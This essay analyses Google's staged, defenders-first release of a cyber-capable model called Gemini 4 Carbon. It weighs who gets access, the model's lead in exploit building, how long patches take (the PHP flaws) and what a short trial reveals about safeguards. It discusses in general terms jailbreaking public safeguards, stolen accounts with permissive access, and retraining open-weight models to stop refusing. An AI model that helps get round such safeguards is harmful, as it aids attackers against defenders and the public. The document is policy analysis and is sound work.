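In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI announced a plan to offer qualifying "users and customers" working on cyber defence tiered access to enhanced capabilities in its latest models. At the time, it was still deciding which capabilities to offer widely and which to restrict. By May 2026, it had given the ExploitGym researchers special access to GPT-5.4. But the December 2025 plan and one research arrangement don't establish who can join OpenAI's scheme a year later, or what members receive.

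The main advantage of a separate version is that it can reduce wrongful refusals without loosening the public safeguards. In the invented example of 10,000 cyber requests, security teams received 150 of the 198 wrongful refusals. If two-thirds of their requests went to a permissive model that refused none of them, about 100 of those refusals would disappear, and the public filter wouldn't let through any more malicious requests. Google could even make that filter stricter, but teams that Fairwind hasn't admitted would then be worse off than before. Fairwind has only about 650 partners, so this would affect nearly all security teams.

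### Hard cases

Independent security researchers seem to have no way into Fairwind, because Google vets organisations and partners can give access only to their internal teams. A freelancer whom a partner hospital hires for a month might not count as internal. Independent researchers can still use CodeMender with the public version of Carbon, but may run into refusals when they try to prove that a flaw is serious.

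Excluding individuals leaves a gap, though it is understandable because an organisation has a legal identity, a history and something to lose. Google could accept individuals with a long record of responsibly reporting flaws, which is arguably better evidence of good character than a company's registration papers. OpenAI's plan mentioned users as well as customers, so it left room for individuals. OpenAI also planned free scans for some non-commercial open-source projects, which would help their maintainers without giving them a less restricted model.

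A firm that sells attack tools is a difficult case for the opposite reason, since it could easily have the staff, the security controls and the Google Cloud contract. Some of these firms sell software that companies use to test their own defences, and others sell exploits to whoever pays. Google's rules ban reselling access to the model, but selling an exploit the model has written is different from reselling access. The defensive-purpose requirement should rule out selling the exploit to an attacker. That is hard to enforce when the buyer claims to be testing its own network, so much depends on the background check.

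Governments pose the same problem on a larger scale. They are in Google's first priority group, and many hack other countries' computers as well as protecting their own. Restricting access to internal security teams helps if the defensive and offensive branches are separate. But Google would struggle to notice if the defensive branch passed an exploit to the offensive one, especially if Google had agreed not to keep the prompts.

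A stolen account worries me less in the case of any one careful partner than across the whole programme.

If each of 650 partners had a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account with permissive access, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be over 99%. Over a 13-day head start, it would be about 21%, or lower if only some partners had the model. Keeping a permissive version available for years therefore carries a much higher risk of theft than a short period of early access.

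Phishing-resistant logins stop the most common trick, a fake page that collects passwords, but they don't stop malware on an engineer's laptop from taking over a session already in progress. In July, partners could reach 3.5 Flash Cyber only through CodeMender, but Google Cloud now offers the cyber versions directly, so an attacker who took over a session could give the model any instruction. Since 30 October, customers have been able to log the size and timing of every request, which could help them notice a sudden burst of activity at night. The logs never contain the prompts or answers, so under zero data retention it might be impossible to find out which exploits the attacker had built.

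Defenders outside the favoured countries may face an obstacle before any vetting, because an organisation that can't become a Google Cloud customer can't apply in the usual way. Flynn describes the partners as global, and Google Cloud runs Neon for cyber from the United States and the European Union as well as through a worldwide service, but the location of the servers doesn't determine who is eligible. A new security team in a poor country may also have little history for Google to check, even if it needs access more than a large bank does.

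Such a team can still benefit when a partner fixes widely used software. A patch to PHP protects a website in Malawi as well as one in California, if somebody installs it. But nobody in the programme is likely to look for flaws in software that a country's tax office or hospitals wrote for themselves.

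## The case for releasing Carbon to defenders first

Google has explained why defenders should get a model like Carbon before other customers do. *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI, a Specialized AI Model* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the July announcement of a restricted security model, in which Google promised "frontline defenders a head start" on critical flaws and protection against wider misuse. On its Fairwind page, Google DeepMind warns that "in the wrong hands, the same capabilities can become an equally powerful threat".

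Google gave more practical reasons on 28 October. Franzen quotes its plan to release Carbon broadly "as soon as possible" after gathering feedback and working on the guardrails. Cornelißen reports that Google described the rollout as deliberately cautious and mentioned the US government's voluntary testing of new models.

Put together, these reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. Carbon gives attackers abilities they can't already get from other models.
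2. Defenders who get Carbon early turn that access into fixes.
3. The delay before general release is long enough for those fixes to matter.
4. Limited use improves the safeguards before the public gets the model.

The argument could hold even if some of these claims were false. Better safeguards alone might justify a trial period, and so might the fixes that defenders made in time. But there would be little reason to wait if Carbon gave attackers no additional help. The government testing is a reason to delay the general release, but not a reason to give defenders the model in the meantime.

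### What Carbon adds for attackers

On 28 October, attackers could already pay for Argon or a rival's model, so releasing Carbon would add to the danger only if it was more useful to them than those models. Google ignores rivals' models when it measures uplift under its safety framework.

Carbon had a clear lead in building exploits. On ExploitGym, with safeguards off, it beat both GPT-6 Astra and Argon by more than 12 percentage points. Argon had been generally available for 15 days at the time.

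Carbon gained less than five points over Argon at finding and patching flaws, but made a larger gain at exploiting them. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It* (Park, 2026) reports that the technology site Ars Technica described Carbon as just a slightly improved Argon. If that were true of everything Carbon does, it would be a good argument against the staged release, because there is little point in holding back a model that is nearly the same as one anyone can buy.

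A stronger objection is that attackers don't get the abilities measured in these tests. Argon, GPT-6 Astra and the public version of Carbon all have safeguards, so how much Carbon helps attackers depends partly on whose safeguards are easiest to get around. If Argon were easy to jailbreak and Carbon very hard, most attackers would stay with Argon. Google has published no misuse results for Carbon with its safeguards on, so outsiders can't tell how they compare. That uncertainty favours some caution at launch, since a company has more reason to wait when it doesn't yet know how well its new safeguards will hold.

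Attackers can avoid a company's safeguards by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing. Restricting Carbon would achieve very little if one of these models matched it. But on 16 October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading models by about half a year (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Models improve a lot on these tests in that time. The best model in the original ExploitGym experiments, published in May, solved 17.5% of the tasks, so an open-weight model with the usual lag would probably have been far below Carbon in October.

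So the premise holds for exploit building, at least at launch. Carbon's lead in finding flaws was much smaller, and newer models soon overtook it. Google can't keep an ability from attackers for long by restricting one model while competing models, or Google's own next model, go on general sale.

### Whether early access leads to fixes

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and the people who run the software install it. Anthropic's experience suggests that these steps are slow. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of the company's public ledger of flaws found with its AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix.

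The true rate of repair may be much higher than that. Some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and many of the reports may be recent. If every fix took exactly 90 days and 80% of the reports were less than 90 days old, the ledger would show only 20% fixed, even though maintainers would eventually fix everything. Still, attackers can use whatever is unpatched today, so a low current rate weakens the case for a short head start even if maintainers eventually fix most of the flaws.

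Fairwind partners may also fix flaws faster than the maintainers in the ledger, because many will be examining their own code. The parcel locker company can find its missing line, add it and update its lockers without asking anyone. A volunteer who maintains a free library has to read a stranger's report, work out whether it is right and fix the flaw without breaking thousands of programs that use the library.

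Other partners are less able to fix the flaws they find. A hospital usually buys its software, so Carbon might help it discover a flaw that only the supplier can patch. The hospital could still protect itself by disconnecting the affected machine or blocking outside access to it, but this is disruptive. Technology platforms can do more good with early access because one of their fixes may protect many customers.

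Google does not appear to have published how many flaws Fairwind partners have fixed, with Carbon or with earlier models. The security results that Newzroom dot Africa reports from the staged release, such as the two reclassified bugs and the quickly found zero-days, involve finding flaws or assessing how dangerous they are. The same account gives accuracy figures for Project Fortify's scanning and sorting but not for its repairs.

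Even if partners fixed many flaws, early access to Carbon would not account for all the patches, because partners already had Argon. If Carbon found everything on SEC-bench Pro that Argon did, Argon missed only about 5% of Carbon's discoveries there. Partners could probably have used Argon to find most of the flaws they found with Carbon in early November.

Carbon's larger advantage, for both defenders and attackers, is in proving that a flaw is exploitable. Such proof can speed up repairs by changing what engineers work on first, as with the two bugs that Google reclassified. But Google released Carbon to the public before finishing responsible disclosure of those bugs.

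The history of one PHP flaw shows both the value and the limits of such a proof. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit found the flaw in 2024, but PHP's officials took no action afterward. Engineers disagreed about how to fix it. They feared that a patch might break existing programs, create new ways to crash servers, or require changes to many extensions that other people maintained.

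According to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. It said the fix was also delayed because the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy and nobody knew how to use the flaw to run commands on a server. Then, in August 2026, a review by AI companies drew serious attention to both PHP flaws.

AI could remove one of these obstacles by showing that the flaw was dangerous. A model can also draft several patches in an afternoon. But a small team that works by consensus still has to choose which old programs a PHP fix may break, and it may take weeks to agree. Early access therefore probably speeds up some fixes, particularly in software that partners control. There is no public evidence of how many of those fixes came from Carbon.

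### Thirteen days

Deutscher reported that access was due to start later in the launch week, so the defenders' head start was probably a little shorter than the 13 days between the announcement and general release. If access started on Friday 30 October, the first defenders had 11 days, seven of them working days. Pogorelec reports that other partners were to join gradually, so they would have had less time. Google's own teams had a longer head start than any partner because they had been using Carbon before the announcement.

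Argon had followed the same timetable exactly four weeks earlier. Franzen reports that Google introduced it to approved security partners on 30 September and opened it more widely 13 days later, on 13 October.

That would be a surprising coincidence if Google had held each model back until it had enough evidence about fixes or safeguards. Carbon was better at building exploits, so there was a case for holding it longer. Two releases are too few to prove that Google followed a fixed schedule, but that seems the most likely explanation.

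Even a short delay can let defenders patch a flaw before attackers can exploit it. Let *D* be the number of days defenders need, after getting the model, to find a flaw, patch it and get the patch installed. Let *A* be the number of days attackers need, after the general release, to find the same flaw and build an exploit. Defenders finish first when *D* is less than *A* if everyone gets the model at once, or when *D* is less than *A* + 13 if defenders get it 13 days early. The table uses an assumed value of 20 days for *A*.

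| Defenders need | If everyone starts together | With a 13-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Defenders win by 5 days | Defenders win by 18 days |
| 30 days | Attackers win by 10 days | Defenders win by 3 days |
| 63 days | Attackers win by 43 days | Attackers win by 30 days |

The delay changes the winner only in the middle row, where defenders are slower than attackers by less than 13 days. In the last row, it cuts the time attackers have to use the flaw from 43 days to 30. That may spare some victims, though a fast attacker can do most of the damage in the first week.

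The 63 days in the last row come from the PHP case. Cornelißen reports that Wiz found the flaws with Argon on 19 August, and PHP released its patches on 21 October. Argon reached the general public on 13 October, 55 days after Wiz found the flaws. That is more than four times the head start that Carbon's first users got, but the patches still came eight days after Argon's public release.

PHP is unusually hard to repair because so many websites depend on it. Most repairs are simpler, but flaws in widely used software can do the most harm. A 13-day head start therefore gives a company time to repair some of its own code, but it is too short for much of the software that everyone shares.

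Releasing a patch starts a second race, since attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that the PHP fixes covered versions 8.2 to 8.5. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to confirm it had installed. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) adds that mass activity by attackers began shortly after the release and that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP.

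This second race adds to the risk of releasing Carbon generally, because Carbon improved on Argon most at turning known flaws into exploits. Suppose a partner publishes a patch on 6 November and half of its customers haven't installed it by 10 November. Anyone who can get past Carbon's safeguards then has a better tool for attacking those customers, and can use the patch to find the flaw.

It is unclear whether attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws before the patches came out. InfoQ reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the release. Chainguard, a software security company, shipped fixes before the agreed date, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended this by citing reports of exploitation. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that Chainguard was wrong to ship early.

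Whoever is right, the dispute shows a weakness in any head start, because the more organisations know about an unpatched flaw, the more likely one of them is to leak it or act early. If several Fairwind partners found the same flaw in shared software, they would all have to keep it quiet until the maintainers were ready. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), a report from the day of the patches, has a headline saying that the community "stumbled across the finish line".

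Defenders can move quickly when a warning is urgent enough. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the patches, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reports that five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

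*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the security world overreacted. The lack of mass attacks could mean the danger was smaller than people feared or that the rush to patch worked. Either way, the speed of patching that week is a poor guide to how quickly companies normally fix bugs, because a company can't take its website offline every time a model finds a serious one.

The PHP case is also the best argument for giving defenders access first. OpenAI says frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did, as Constantin reported on the day of the patches. If so, researchers with restricted models gave the maintainers about two months to prepare a fix. If criminals had found the flaws first, the patches might have come only after a wave of break-ins. But because this advantage came from giving a few researchers about two months of access, it supports a long head start much better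 than a 13-day one.

Epoch AI's estimate suggests a later and more serious deadline. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one as capable as Carbon at cyberattacks will appear around late April or May 2027. Google's safeguards and account checks can't restrain someone who uses that model. Defenders therefore have roughly half a year from the announcement to fix what Carbon can find, and the 13 days are only 6% or 7% of that time. The lag could shrink, leaving them less time.

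Defenders can keep their advantage for the rest of that period, even after general release, if the public safeguards work well and enough security teams can use the cyber-permissive version. But 13 days of exclusive access can't make up for safeguards that are easy to get around.

Google could have waited longer, for three months, which would have covered the whole PHP repair with four weeks to spare. But the delay would have kept Carbon from the many security teams outside Fairwind, and rivals would have released stronger models in the meantime. Those are real drawbacks, although the outside teams could have kept using Argon, which is almost as good at finding and patching flaws. A longer restriction would make most sense if several companies agreed to it, so that none lost customers by being careful.

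### What Google could learn from limited use

Google planned to use the trial to refine the safeguards, but the fullest account of its 10 November announcement doesn't mention anything it learned about them. Google could have reported how many wrongful refusals it had corrected, since that number wouldn't help anyone attack the model.

A small group of users can reveal common faults. Suppose 300 engineers each send Carbon 20 requests a day for seven working days, for a total of 42,000 requests. If a fault affects one request in 10,000 at random, at least one engineer has a 98% chance of encountering it. If it affects one in a million, the chance is only 4%. A limited release can therefore catch a filter that often blocks legitimate work, but rarer faults will mostly appear only after Carbon is released to the public.

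These odds apply only to faults that defenders encounter in their normal work, which rarely includes attempting jailbreaks. Trusted defenders are therefore well placed to find requests that the safeguards wrongly block, but not ones they wrongly allow.

Google would learn more about the second question by paying people to break the public version, which it could have done without giving Carbon to defenders. The need for a trial period is therefore a reason for some limited release, but only a weak reason for giving defenders access first.

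If Google released the model to everyone, some of the people who found gaps would be criminals who kept quiet about them. Google therefore might not learn faster that way, even though millions of people would soon find gaps that a few hundred had missed. It also can't take back an exploit after the model has written it. Fixing even one serious gap during the trial could justify a two-week delay, which would do little harm to Google and most of its customers.

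The trial would be more convincing if Google had said publicly what result would have made it wait longer, such as a severe jailbreak that it couldn't fix. Google did leave itself free to extend the trial, since its 28 October announcement gave no date for the general release. But without a published criterion for failure, nobody outside the company can tell whether it released Carbon on 10 November because the trial had gone well or because it had already planned to release it that day. The exact match with Argon's timetable makes the second explanation more plausible.

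### How outsiders judged the staging

Several commentators wrote about the restriction within two days of the launch, before they could know how short it would be. O'Shei (2026), an independent developer who teaches at Université Paris 8, accepted Google's reasoning in *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*. O'Shei wrote that proving an exploit is the cleanest way to confirm a flaw but also makes the model an offensive tool. In O'Shei's view, Google held back general access because of this dual-use capability.

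O'Shei's argument gives Google a reason never to release a version of Carbon without guardrails to the public, because the model was just as able to build exploits on 10 November as on 28 October. It gives much less support to a two-week delay for a version with guardrails. O'Shei also thought that production use would be the real test of whether Google's good results on honesty and containment held up.

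Cornelißen, who writes for IT professionals in Germany, treated the restriction mainly as a planning problem. He pointed out that the large AI companies now tend to give their strongest models to defenders first, and advised development teams to plan around a model they could already use. Aleinikov (2026), a cloud and security engineer, also considered the lack of public access, along with benchmarks and cost per task, when discussing who the model was for in *Gemini 4 Carbon Review*.

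Cornelißen also raised a drawback for safety, noting that outsiders could not check any of Google's claims about Carbon's behaviour while only programme members could test it. A staged release can therefore delay independent criticism as well as misuse. Google could largely solve this problem by admitting a few independent researchers along with the defenders and letting them publish what they find.

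The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026) contains the clearest version of the charge that the restriction was marketing. It carries the heading "Gated Rollout Is the Product" and describes the ExploitGym gains as "offensive capability dressed in defensive packaging". The article is AI-assisted and has no named author, so it shouldn't count for much as expert opinion. Its request for case studies from Fairwind partners, with data on how long they took to patch flaws, is sensible.

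The charge that Google restricted Carbon for publicity is plausible. Restricting a model suggests to customers that it is powerful, and Google later used Carbon's cyber performance to sell it to developers. But a cautious company would also restrict a powerful model, and Google may have wanted both safety and publicity. The 13-day delay doesn't settle the matter, because it cost so little in lost sales that a company interested only in publicity could have afforded it.

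Others might suspect that Carbon wasn't ready, which Google partly admitted when it said the guardrails needed more work. Franzen noted that Google launched Carbon without a timetable for each product or technical specifications for developers like those it had published for Argon, but he didn't conclude that Google was hiding an unfinished model. He also quoted Varun Mohan, who leads Google's coding product Antigravity, as saying that Fairwind partners would get Carbon before Antigravity users because the model can find and patch vulnerabilities. Mohan works for Google, so his statement repeats the company's explanation and doesn't independently support it.

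If the public safeguards weren't finished on 28 October, Google was right to delay the public release, and vetted defenders could do useful work with Carbon in the meantime. The objection would then be to how Google presented the delay, because a company that needs two more weeks to finish a product deserves less credit for restraint than one that holds back a finished product.

VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's ledger is the most substantial criticism from within the security industry, although it concerns Anthropic's scheme rather than Google's. VulnCheck judges a defenders-first programme by how many flaws people have fixed, which is a harder test than how many a model has found. Google could make the same test possible for Carbon by publishing how many flaws its partners had patched with it by 10 November, and how many of those they had been unable to find or prove with Argon.
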